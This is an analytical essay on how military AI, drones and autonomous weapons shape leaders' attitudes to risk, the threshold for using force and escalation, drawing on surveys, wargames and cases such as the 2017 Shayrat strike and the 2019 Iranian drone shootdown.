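# How artificial intelligence changes military leaders' attitudes to risk and their part in battlefield decisions

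## Who decides in war, and what risk means to them

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work in war that once needed human judgement, such as recognising a missile launcher in a satellite image, steering an aircraft, ranking targets or advising a headquarters on an enemy's next move. Armed forces want it because it is fast and can do dangerous work without a crew on board. One worry about its effect on the people who order and direct the use of force is that leaders may start or widen a war more readily if they think they have little to lose. Another is that commanders who leave decisions to a machine may lose control because they learn of its choices too late. Both worries rest on older ideas about command, risk and escalation, many of which strategists worked out during the Cold War with nuclear weapons in mind.

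### From a president to a missile crew

Armed forces sort decisions into three levels. At the strategic level, political leaders and their senior advisers decide whether to use force, for what purpose and within what limits. At the operational level, the commander of a region or a campaign turns that purpose into a plan that sets out which objectives to pursue, with which forces and in what order. At the tactical level, those in ships, aircraft and ground units decide how to fight a particular engagement.

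The American strike on Syria's Shayrat airfield in April 2017 passed through all three. On 4 April a nerve-agent attack killed civilians in Idlib province, and President Trump condemned it. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, guessed that he might want to act quickly and drew up options in about a day, before the White House had formally asked for any (Capaccio, 2017). Trump chose to hit the base from which, according to American intelligence, the attacking aircraft had flown. Shortly after 4:35 p.m. New York time on 6 April, General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, and told him to carry out the attack. Votel passed the order on by secure video link without waiting for the written authorisation. About three hours after the president's order, two destroyers in the eastern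 Mediterranean, USS Ross and USS Porter, fired 59 Tomahawk cruise missiles; a sixtieth malfunctioned. The missiles reached the airfield an hour later.

The order for the missile strike on Syria came with political limits. *Trump Orders Missile Attack in Retaliation for Syrian Chemical Strikes* (Garamone, 2017), the military's own account, quotes a Pentagon spokesman who called the strike proportional and said that American officers had warned the Russian forces in advance. Defence officials pointed out to Capaccio that the missiles had not cratered the runways.

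Officers between Votel and the ships' crews also had choices to make. Task & Purpose's *Here's How The Navy's Tomahawk Missiles Are Supposed To Work* describes the usual procedure. A mid-level officer at the fleet works out which ship should fire which version of the missile at which target, and offers the admiral in charge one or more plans. The crew receives mission packages that planners have prepared mostly elsewhere, loads them into the missiles and fires when ordered. According to the U.S. Navy, the destroyers' crews had rehearsed the launch twice, and they coordinated flight paths so that the missiles would arrive together. But the sailors did not choose the target and had no say in whether to attack.

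Subordinates also influenced their superiors' decisions. Trump made the final decision, but he chose among options that Central Command had framed before he asked. A machine that helped write such options would influence a strategic decision even though nobody had given it any authority.

A larger war lengthens the chain of decisions between the president and each strike. In a March 2026 briefing, transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, General Dan Caine recounted the opening of the American campaign against Iran. Trump's final order reached Central Command through the secretary at 3:38 p.m. on 27 February: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. For an attack of that size, a president approves a purpose and a plan, and relies on others to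 have checked the individual targets.

One target in that campaign was an elementary school next to an Iranian naval base. The Intercept (2026) reported that the strike killed at least 175 people, most of them children. It cited two American officials, who said a military investigation had preliminarily found that Central Command hit the school because it relied on long outdated coordinates from another defence agency. Three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). On these accounts, the error was made well above whoever released the weapon and well below the president. Asking only whether "a human" decided is therefore a mistake, because many people did, and each took something on trust from the others.

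Military leaders have always delegated authority in this way. They give it to subordinates within limits, often through rules of engagement, which state when and against what the subordinates may fire. With AI, leaders can also delegate authority to machines.

### Beliefs about danger and the willingness to gamble

"Risk" covers both risk perception and risk attitude, which can vary independently. Risk perception is what a decision-maker believes about how likely the possible outcomes are and how bad they would be. Risk attitude is how willing that person is to gamble, given those beliefs.

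In an invented case, an enemy battery will certainly kill 30 soldiers this week if a commander leaves it alone. A successful raid would silence the battery with no deaths, while a failed one would bring the week's deaths to 100. The commander puts the chance of success at 60 per cent, so the raid would lead to 0.4 × 100 = 40 deaths on average, against 30 for doing nothing. A commander who only wants the fewest expected deaths would not raid. The raid becomes worthwhile only when 100 × (1 − *p*) is less than 30, which means the chance of success *p* must exceed 70 per cent. That figure is this commander's threshold for using force, the point at which action looks better than the alternatives.

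The commander might order the raid after all because fresh intelligence raises the estimated chance of success to 80 per cent, which lowers the expected deaths to 20. In that case only the commander's perception of risk has changed, and it has become more accurate if the intelligence is right. Alternatively, the estimate might stay at 60 per cent, and the commander might order the raid because of an attitude to risk, finding a certain loss of 30 intolerable and being willing to risk more deaths for a chance of losing nobody.

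Uncrewed aircraft give a further reason. If they fly the raid and fail, the battery survives and kills its 30 soldiers as before, but nobody else dies. At a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected toll is then 0.4 × 30 = 12 deaths. If the commander counts only lives, the raid is now worth flying at any chance of success above zero, whereas the threshold before was 70 per cent. The commander is no bolder than before, and accepts worse odds only because failure now kills fewer people.

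In all these cases, an outside observer sees the same change, from no raid to a raid. The observer can tell the cases apart only by knowing what the commander believed, so studies that record only what leaders did cannot show that a technology has made them reckless.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out in 1979, is the most common account of how attitudes to risk shift. They argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the state of affairs they regard as normal, and give losses more weight than equal gains. In one pair of hypothetical choices, 80 per cent of their respondents preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred the gamble, although its expected loss was 3,200 against a certain 3,000. People who see themselves as losing therefore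 tend to gamble more. The pattern can reverse when the probabilities are small, because people give slim chances too much weight, which is one reason they buy insurance. Applying the theory to heads of government takes some care, because the respondents were choosing between imaginary sums of money. In a dispute over territory, each side may also take its own claim as the reference point, so that both see themselves as losing.

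Anger can also change leaders' attitudes to risk. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, draws on experiments in which angry people accepted more risk when avenging a past harm. He separates this from the calmer assessment of how much harm a loss has done and how to prevent another. A pilot's death could affect attitudes to risk in both ways at once, but whether the loss of a machine does so is an empirical question.

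### Escalation, chosen and unchosen

The commander in the invented case knew every possible outcome, but in a real conflict the other side responds, and its response may be the most damaging consequence of an action. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or geographical scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the American research institute RAND, adds that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, using a single new weapon may count as escalation even though dropping more bombs of the usual kind on the usual targets may not. Strategists call it vertical escalation when the fighting grows more intense and horizontal escalation when it spreads to new places.

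Leaders sometimes escalate deliberately, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break a stalemate. Germany knew that it was crossing a line, and its decision helped bring the United States into the war sooner than Germany had expected. Both a leader's estimate of the risk and appetite for it affect such a choice.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something that it does not expect the other side to see as escalatory. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after American leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to signal that it would fight, but its signals were too subtle, and its leaders did not realise that Washington had missed them. In a smaller case, during NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawks, the missiles also used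 at Shayrat, for one air-defence target purely because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. The fault in such cases lies in risk perception, because those who act fail to count one of the gamble's possible outcomes.

Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for months.

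The remedies also differ. A threat may deter an enemy who is considering a deliberate step, but it won't stop one from crossing a threshold they don't know about, so RAND recommended making thresholds clear. To guard against accidents, it recommended training, discipline and sound rules of engagement. Sources use these terms differently, though. Barrett (2016), in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, uses "inadvertent" for a nuclear conflict that begins when one country mistakes an exercise, the weather or a malfunction for an attack.

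Historians and strategists also dispute how often any of this leads to war. Writing about incidents in the South China Sea and the Middle East, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation (CNAS, 2024). That seems right, but a war that one side authorises can still result from inadvertent escalation by the other. Chinese leaders authorised their intervention in Korea, for example, but the Americans had not meant to provoke it.

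The usual picture of escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described one with 44 rungs in 1965, more than half of them involving some use of nuclear weapons. Thomas Schelling, an economist, was more interested in what separates one rung from the next. He saw thresholds as lines that "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity", which an adversary could recognise without any agreement. He also developed the idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state presses its opponent by raising a danger that neither fully controls. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a scholarly exchange, notes that this strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. In 1977, Richard Smoke treated escalation as a chain of action and reaction in which each side responds to the threshold it believes the other has crossed.

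RAND found the image of an escalation ladder useful but misleading. Nobody can say for certain whether killing a leader is a higher or lower rung than bombing a city, and people climb ladders deliberately, whereas states can escalate without meaning to. RAND preferred to compare escalation to crossing a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. It described Europe's leaders in July 1914 as attempting that crossing when they could barely see.

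### Three kinds of machine and one overworked metaphor

Writers on AI and war often use evidence about one technology to support claims about another. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted aircraft is uncrewed but not autonomous, because people steer it and fire its weapons. A Tomahawk missile finds its way by comparing the ground below with a stored contour map, but it is not an autonomous weapon in this sense when people have picked its target. A decision-support system analyses information and recommends targets or courses of action to a person who decides.

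Decision support is also older than the current wave of AI. Rosenthal and Rowe, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, described mathematical tools that plan Tomahawk strikes for a whole fleet in seconds while keeping firepower in reserve. The Federation of American Scientists reports that preparing the mission data alone took 24 to 80 hours for an older version of the missile. These are different tasks, so the figures do not show a speed-up from days to seconds, but they do show that a computer can take over one step of a decision while people keep the rest.

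The metaphor of a loop describes a person's role in what a weapon system does. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until someone approves. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. A ship's defensive gun is an autonomous weapon with humans on the loop when it shoots at incoming missiles in automatic mode while sailors supervise.

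The arrangements these labels describe can change. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a RAND Europe study for the British government, Black, Eken and colleagues expect autonomy to vary from system to system and even from mission to mission. They add that one country can hardly judge from afar how much control people keep over another's systems, since a software update could change it. The loop metaphor also fits decision support poorly. An officer who approves a recommended target is in the loop by definition, but the software has already influenced which targets came up for approval.

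Evidence about one kind of machine should therefore not be assumed to apply to another. Experiments on the loss of a drone involve an aircraft with no crew aboard but a human pilot controlling it remotely. Their results apply to autonomous weapons only if leaders care about the absence of a crew but not the absence of an operator. When an autonomous weapon provokes an enemy, there may be no pilot or gunner whose intentions can be examined, only the person who activated it and those who set its limits. RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* described inadvertent escalation in a wargame that involved such systems.

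AI can change leaders' view of risk, and it can remove them from some decisions. Discussions of military AI tend to treat these two effects as one, but AI can have either effect or both. A Tomahawk cruise missile puts no pilot in danger, so it can make a strike look less risky to the president who orders it, but people still choose the targets. When software recommends targets for crewed bombers, the aircrew face the old dangers, but a machine does part of the choosing. Leaders' view of risk can change through what they stand to lose, what they believe about the odds, or how ready they are to gamble. They can lose their part in a decision by delegating it on purpose or by merely keeping the right to approve what a machine has already worked out.

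## Fewer soldiers at risk and the decision to use force

The simplest argument about uncrewed weapons and war is that leaders will use force more often when it endangers fewer of their own soldiers. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, derive this from a standard idea in the study of international politics. Governments in a dispute weigh what they could gain by fighting against what they would lose, and they settle if a bargain looks better than war. Nuclear weapons raise the expected losses from war, so there are more bargains that both sides prefer to fighting. Armed drones lower the expected losses for the side that has them, so there should be fewer such bargains.

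The attention a lost aircraft attracts can depend on whether it carried a pilot, as two incidents over Bosnia in 1995 show. The American pilot Scott O'Grady was shot down and spent six days evading capture, and his rescue became a major media event. A Predator drone that went down in the same conflict in August attracted far less attention.

### The sum with and without a crew

Reduced to a sum, the value of attacking is the chance of success times the value of the aim, minus the expected costs. Suppose a leader is considering an air raid on a weapons factory. Destroying it is worth 100 to the leader, on a scale where doing nothing counts as zero, and the chance of success is 60 per cent. If crews fly the mission, the expected costs come to 70, mostly because airmen may die or fall into enemy hands:

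0.6 × 100 − 70 = −10

Uncrewed aircraft with the same chance of success bring the expected costs down to 20:

0.6 × 100 − 20 = +40

The leader calls off the first raid and orders the second, although the leader's attitude to risk has not changed. The raid is worth flying with crews only if the chance of success exceeds 70 per cent, but with machines 20 per cent is enough. Using machines also makes smaller aims worth fighting for. At a 60 per cent chance of success, the factory has to be worth about 117 to justify sending crews, but only about 33 for machines.

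The decision depends largely on the alternatives to the raid. If inspectors could close the factory under an agreement the leader values at 50, even the uncrewed raid would be the worse choice.

A lower threshold for using force is not necessarily bad. Walsh and Schulzke cite the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who holds that armed forces have a duty to protect their own people as far as they can. A government that can stop a massacre without losing pilots also has a better reason to try. The serious objection is that some of the risk may only have moved to other people.

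### Moral hazard and the consent of voters

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because somebody else will bear the loss. The term comes from insurance, where a policyholder may become careless about a danger that the policy covers. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps applied the idea to drones. According to Walsh and Schulzke, Kaag and Kreps argue that a country that risks none of its own soldiers can fight wars with poor prospects or doubtful justification, because foreigners suffer the consequences.

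Suppose the factory raid would also do 50 units of harm to civilians nearby, which the leader ignores. Counting that harm, the uncrewed raid has a value of 60 − 20 − 50 = −10, but the leader still values it at +40. If the raid had needed crews, the leader would have called it off to protect them, which would incidentally have spared the civilians.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, cited by Walsh and Schulzke, estimated that civilians made up between 11 and 39 per cent of the casualties of American drone strikes in Pakistan. Defenders of drones reply that an aircraft able to watch a target for hours can wait until bystanders have left, so drones may reduce the risk to civilians as well as to pilots. That may make each strike safer for civilians, but it does not help them if there are many more strikes.

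In a democracy, voters who dislike losing soldiers force the government to explain why a war is worth it. Peter Singer, who writes on military technology, argued that politicians who never have to send a condolence letter stop treating war and peace as weighty matters. Kaag and Kreps feared that leaders would no longer need "popular permission to go to war".

Libya in 2011 came close to what they had in mind. American drones carried out 145 attacks there between April and October, alongside crewed aircraft. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. In a report to Congress that June, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because it involved no ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties.

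Secrecy can weaken consent further. Schleusener points out in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons* that American drone strikes have moved between military and covert authorities, which answer to different congressional committees and follow different disclosure rules.

### Presidents and their advisers

If the argument is right, leaders who have drones should order attacks they would otherwise have refused. The American record fits this only loosely. Macdonald and Schneider report in *How Will Trump Wage War?* that uncrewed strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan rose from about 50 under George W. Bush to more than 500 under Barack Obama. They attribute part of the rise to temperament, but acknowledge that drones had also become better and more numerous.

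Their evidence comes from an earlier study, *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017), which estimated how willing Bush and Obama were to take risks during the Afghanistan War from the verbs each used. Bush's attitude to risk varied with the situation, whereas Obama's stayed constant from year to year. Macdonald and Schneider concluded that drones suited a cautious president, while Bush was more willing to send crewed aircraft.

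On this account, a leader's attitude to risk influences the choice of weapon. There is no sign that using drones changes that attitude, since Obama's barely changed during years of heavy drone use. But two presidents are a small sample, and politicians choose their words to persuade. Schleusener reports that players in Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames accepted a higher risk of escalation when the aircraft had no crew. They may have become bolder or only had less to lose, since no crew was at risk.

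The timing of the strikes also suggests that temperament was not the main cause. Walsh and Schulzke count four strikes in Pakistan in 2007 and 34 in 2008, when Bush was still president. His administration had just begun to allow "signature strikes", attacks on groups of armed men who behaved like militants but whose identities were unconfirmed. Total strikes reached 119 in 2010 and fell to 48 in 2012, a decline they associate with tighter rules. The drone pilots' safety may have made the campaign possible, but it was the same throughout, so it cannot explain why the campaign grew and then shrank.

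Domestic politics seems to matter too. Chavez and Gannon (2023) studied American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use more technologically advanced forces. They argue that politically vulnerable presidents want to avoid losses and to control how an operation looks. The data describe operations that took place, so they are better evidence of what presidents chose to send than of whether they would have stayed out without that technology.

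Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former member of Obama's National Security Council staff, wrote in CNAS's *Weird Birds* (2018) that a civilian official who proposed sending an F-35 fighter or a special forces team would have raised eyebrows, while proposing a drone was normal. Drones appealed to the former senior officials, mainly from the same administration, whom Schulman interviewed for CNAS's *Behind The Magical Thinking* (2018), because they created options where there had been none at an acceptable cost.

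Those officials worried enough about a lower threshold for using force to insist that senior policymakers oversee the strikes personally. Schulman noted that this safeguard is flawed because people leave their posts. She also found that legal and policy barriers often made a strike easier to pursue than a non-military measure. All this testimony comes from people with a reputation to protect, and outsiders have little to check it against. C4ISRNET's *What can the White House learn from how Obama managed drones* (2018) argued that a full study of the programme would require government disclosures.

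There is less evidence from other countries. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have flown reconnaissance over Pakistan, but it rarely violated Pakistani airspace until it had built up a drone fleet. In 2017 it sent drones across the border several times, and Pakistan shot one down that June. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) suggests that the drones allowed Iran to fly missions it had been unwilling to fly with crewed aircraft.

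### Officers and voters in experiments

In an experiment that varied only the means of attack, Lin-Greenberg gave 78 officers at American military colleges a scenario in which a hostile state was developing chemical weapons and the United States planned to destroy the plant. In different versions, ground troops, a crewed bomber or a drone would carry out the attack. Every version gave a 50 per cent chance that the enemy would attack the American force and a moderate likelihood that the operation would succeed. The officers said whether they would advise launching it.

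When he put the same question to 303 members of the public, the type of force made no significant difference. He then asked 1,609 adults whether they approved of the government's plan, this time also varying the likelihood of success.

| Force | Officers who would launch | Public approval, low likelihood of success | Public approval, high likelihood of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 16% | 53% |
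| Crewed aircraft | 31% | 20% | 61% |
| Drone | 63% | 40% | 77% |

The officers' answers are the best direct evidence that removing the crew lowers the threshold for using force. The groups were small, with about 26 officers in each, but the difference between the answers of those offered ground troops and those offered a drone is too large to be due to chance. A third of the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces when explaining their answer. More than a third of that group still would not have launched the attack. Some officers in the experiment feared that a failed raid would provoke the enemy into using the weapons the raid was meant to destroy.

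Lin-Greenberg also had seven teams plan a reconnaissance flight near a hostile border, using a crewed aircraft, a drone or both. Six chose the drone alone and one chose both. Because the exercise required a flight, the result shows that planners prefer drones to crews for a given mission, but not that they would fly more missions.

Members of the public cared more about winning than about keeping soldiers out of danger. Replacing ground troops with a drone raised approval by about 24 percentage points, while changing the likelihood of success from low to high raised it by 37 to 41 points. More people approved of sending ground troops on a mission likely to succeed than of sending a drone on one likely to fail. This agrees with earlier work by the political scientists Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, who argued that Americans will tolerate considerable losses in a war they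 expect to win.

Walsh and Schulzke found a smaller effect. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and another 1,202 recruited online, about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. In the representative sample, the odds that a respondent would give the attack the strongest support were 28 per cent lower with ground troops than with drones. Attacks with drones and with crewed aircraft received similar support. But respondents who read about crewed aircraft also read that the militants probably had no weapons that could reach the planes, so using drones offered little extra safety.

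CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), a survey of 2,148 adults, supports this explanation. When the enemy had strong air defences, 58 per cent of respondents chose uncrewed aircraft for a strike, compared with only 23 per cent when it had none. If the objective had little value to national security, respondents tended to want no strike, crewed or uncrewed, although the sum would suggest that people would back drone strikes even for trivial purposes, and the analysts estimated that using drones might add only 10 to 15 per cent to approval.

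Walsh and Schulzke then tested directly for moral hazard. Respondents read that American forces would help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, using drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half read that there were good alternatives to American intervention, and half that the alternatives were unlikely to work. If drones create a moral hazard, respondents offered drones should care less about whether an alternative exists. They did not care less, and support followed roughly the same pattern for all three types of force.

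This result is useful but doesn't settle the matter, because the alternatives in the story were dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops or flying in more Iraqi troops. Respondents were therefore choosing who should fight, not whether anyone should. The test also concerned voters, while Kaag and Kreps were worried about leaders as well. Leaders may respond to what they imagine voters think. Several scholars cited by Walsh and Schulzke found that American policymakers thought the public was far more afraid of casualties than it was. A president who believed this might value drones highly even if they would win over few voters.

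In an experiment described in *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026), expected civilian deaths influenced Americans' support for a strike more than any other factor tested, including the strike's effectiveness and the type of weapon. Respondents would often accept much lower odds of success in exchange for fewer casualties, according to *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative article on the same study. If voters care about the deaths of foreign civilians, a government cannot shift the risks of war onto those civilians without losing support at home, though it may still hide the harm.

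### What the machines still cost

Critics of the argument can also dispute the 20 in the leader's sum. Uncrewed aircraft need maintenance crews, analysts and bases. The officials Schulman interviewed had at first underestimated how much support drones require and overestimated how many were available. A shortage of drones was among their biggest frustrations. A leader who makes the same mistakes may order an attack that they would have rejected with accurate figures.

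Retaliation could add much more to the expected losses. An enemy who cannot hurt the pilot can still attack an embassy, a base or a city. If the raid on the factory brings a 25 per cent chance of a reprisal with losses of 200, the expected losses rise by 50 and the leader's +40 becomes −10. Lin-Greenberg's officers thought about retaliation without prompting. The public may not, because in the CNAS survey a high risk of retaliation made no significant difference to which aircraft people preferred or whether they wanted a strike at all. Lin-Greenberg did find restraint in wargames, but among players who had lost a drone, and this may not apply to a country that a drone has just bombed.

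### Many machines and no pilot

About 100 countries now have access to military drones, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy was still an open question. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns remotely piloted aircraft.

Autonomy can ease some of the limits of remote control. American Firebee drones flew 3,435 sorties over Southeast Asia between 1964 and 1974, but their controllers had to fly nearby in other aircraft and were still in some danger. A modern drone pilot can sit thousands of miles away, but someone still has to fly the aircraft, and an enemy can jam the data link. With software that navigates and finds targets by itself, one person can launch many aircraft that carry on if the link fails, though that person may be unable to call them back.

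Using many cheap drones can raise the chance of success as well as lower the cost. If each drone has a one in ten chance of reaching and destroying the factory, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If the expected cost stays at 20, the result of the leader's calculation rises from +40 to +68. This assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently. If one jammer or software fault can stop them all, sending 20 is little better than sending one.

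Expendable machines could also extend the effect to stronger opponents. Walsh and Schulzke observed that drones offer the greatest political advantage where enemies can shoot down crewed aircraft, but that the slow, poorly defended drones of the time were least useful there. A force that expects to lose most of its drones, and has enough to spare, does not have this problem. A leader might then see little risk in attacking a state with good air defences, although such a state can usually retaliate far more heavily than the militants in most of the experiments. Ukraine already relies on autonomous drones and ground robots against Russia, but this is weak evidence about the threshold for starting a war, because a country under invasion has little choice about whether to fight.

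It is uncertain how voters will judge leaders who send such weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that existing experiments rely almost entirely on American respondents and often use terrorist targets, which may inflate approval. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report three experiments in which Americans blamed a drone's operator less for mistaken civilian deaths as the drone's autonomy increased. If people blame the leader instead, autonomy could bring back some of the political risk that leaders avoid by not sending a crew.

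## How leaders respond when a machine is lost

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had crossed its border from Syria. Russia publicly denied losing an aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. This time Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions on Turkey and moved to stop Russian tourists from going there.

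Lin-Greenberg uses this pair of cases to introduce "remote-controlled restraint", his argument that a government that loses a drone will retaliate less than one that loses a crewed aircraft in the same circumstances. Leaders are more willing to start an operation when no crew is at risk and, if he is right, they are also less likely to widen the conflict when the operation goes wrong.

### Calculation and anger

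Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to come about in two ways, one of which is calculation. Leaders retaliate partly to prevent the next attack, either by destroying the enemy's weapons or by showing that attacks bring punishment. When an attack has done little harm, they have less to prevent, and a large response looks out of proportion. They also face less public pressure to look strong.

Anger makes people more willing to take risks when they are avenging a wrong. Losing a machine should cause less anger than a death.

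Suppose a reprisal carries a 10 per cent chance of a war that would do 300 units of harm, an expected harm of 30. The reprisal is worth ordering if it would prevent the loss of more crews, which the leader values at 50, but not if it would only save some drones valued at 5. Now suppose it would prevent losses valued at 20. A calm leader holds back, but one angry enough to give the danger of war only half its weight counts the expected harm as 15 and attacks. Anger has changed that leader's attitude to risk, whereas only the stakes differ between the crews and the drones.

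Leaders can also stay silent more easily when no pilot has been captured. During the Cold War the United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost over communist countries, even when its rivals displayed the wreckage. It could not stay silent for long after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in 1960 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the summit would very likely have continued if the aircraft had been a drone. Nobody can test that, which is one reason he used wargames.

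### Seven teams and one missile

In 2017 Lin-Greenberg randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams of three to five. Each team played a planning cell at an American air headquarters. In the scenario, the United States is supporting a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. Everything else was identical, and each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for its commander.

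All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes. Two wanted to weaken Katunia's air defences, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of a recovery operation. Two of the three would also have sent troops into Katunia to bring back the bodies.

None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended a strike. One moved later flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted a condemnation at the United Nations, fighter escorts for future drones and the threat of sanctions. The third team proposed a diplomatic protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth planned a show of force near the disputed region.

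Lin-Greenberg (2019) acknowledges in *Game of Drones* that seven games are too few for the statistical analysis that hundreds would allow. As a rough check, though, if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. So the result is unlikely to be luck, although it gives little indication of how large the effect is.

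The discussions suggest that calculation guided the players more than anger did. Some anger showed when an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew announced that "the gloves are off", while players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill. But the note-takers recorded a desire to punish in only two of the three crewed games, and nobody spoke of vengeance. Lin-Greenberg suggests that training in the law of war may discourage such language. Players mostly argued about how to prevent another attack without starting a war. One team that had lost a crew decided to hit a single missile launcher from Dakastan's side of the border. Another chose aircraft hangars because a strike there would probably kill few people.

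The decision to recover the bodies is the best evidence that the deaths changed the players' attitude to risk. An Air Force officer called it an "automatic choice", although it put living soldiers in danger. But soldiers may feel obliged to bring back the dead without having become more willing to take risks in general.

The players also took the loss of a drone more seriously than Lin-Greenberg had expected. Three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation, and some players feared that the next target would be a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg reports in his dissertation that one team first agreed to destroy the missile site but then settled for a show of force. The team that wanted fighter escorts also threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Those escorts would have put American pilots back within reach of the missiles.

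### What officers chose on their own

In the wargames, the loss of the crewed aircraft also meant the deaths of four people, so the effect of having a crew could not be separated from the effect of the deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario and varied what happened to the pilot. The officers chose one of five responses, scored from 1 to 5: no action, a formal diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of military force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the crewed aircraft's pilot survived.

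A dissertation gives a breakdown for 78 officers who considered a scenario in which a militarily strong regional power had shot down either a U-2 with one pilot or a Global Hawk drone in international airspace.

| What the enemy shot down | No action or protest | Sanctions | Show of force | Airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, pilot killed | 14% | 5% | 24% | 57% |
| U-2, pilot captured | 21% | 11% | 42% | 26% |
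| U-2, pilot rescued | 16% | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Global Hawk drone | 42% | 21% | 16% | 21% |

The average score was 4.2 when the pilot died and 3.1 when the aircraft was a drone. The difference between a drone and a surviving pilot was smaller and, with only about 20 officers in each group, could be chance. But it appeared again when Lin-Greenberg surveyed 1,609 members of the public, whose average was about 3.2 when American forces had rescued the pilot and about 2.6 for a drone. One likely reason is that an enemy who fires at a crewed aircraft has shown a willingness to kill, even if the pilot happens to survive.

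Four of the 19 surveyed officers who had lost a drone still chose an airstrike, which none of the wargame teams did. The setting may explain the difference, since the officers answered alone, while in the wargames more senior players sometimes talked their teammates out of retaliation. If so, some of the restraint comes from having to argue for an attack in front of colleagues, and leaders who decide quickly with few advisers may be less restrained.

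CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a 2016 survey experiment, found a similar pattern with a different question. Respondents imagined that a rival in a territorial dispute had shot down one of their country's aircraft, then said whether they would approve of shooting down the rival's next military aircraft, crewed or not. Among 259 Americans, 64 per cent approved if the lost aircraft had carried a crew and 23 per cent if it was a drone. The 656 people surveyed who had an interest in military affairs, about half of whom had served, gave very similar answers.

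In a sample of 263 Indians the difference was too small to be statistically significant, and respondents were much readier than the Americans to escalate over a drone. CNAS suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir may have made them used to border clashes. Across its samples, people who had served in the armed forces were also readier to escalate over a drone than those who had not. Similarly, 37 per cent of Lin-Greenberg's officers wanted a show of force or an airstrike when a strong adversary shot down a drone, compared with 16 per cent of the public. People in these experiments did show restraint over the loss of machines, but soldiers, who advise leaders in a crisis, showed less.

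### Presidents under less tidy conditions

In June 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million American naval drone. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The case is often cited as an example of restraint, though Trump wrote on Twitter that he had stopped a planned attack on three Iranian sites only ten minutes before it was due. He had asked how many people would die and was told 150, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Both the absence of American deaths and the prospect of Iranian ones therefore mattered to him.

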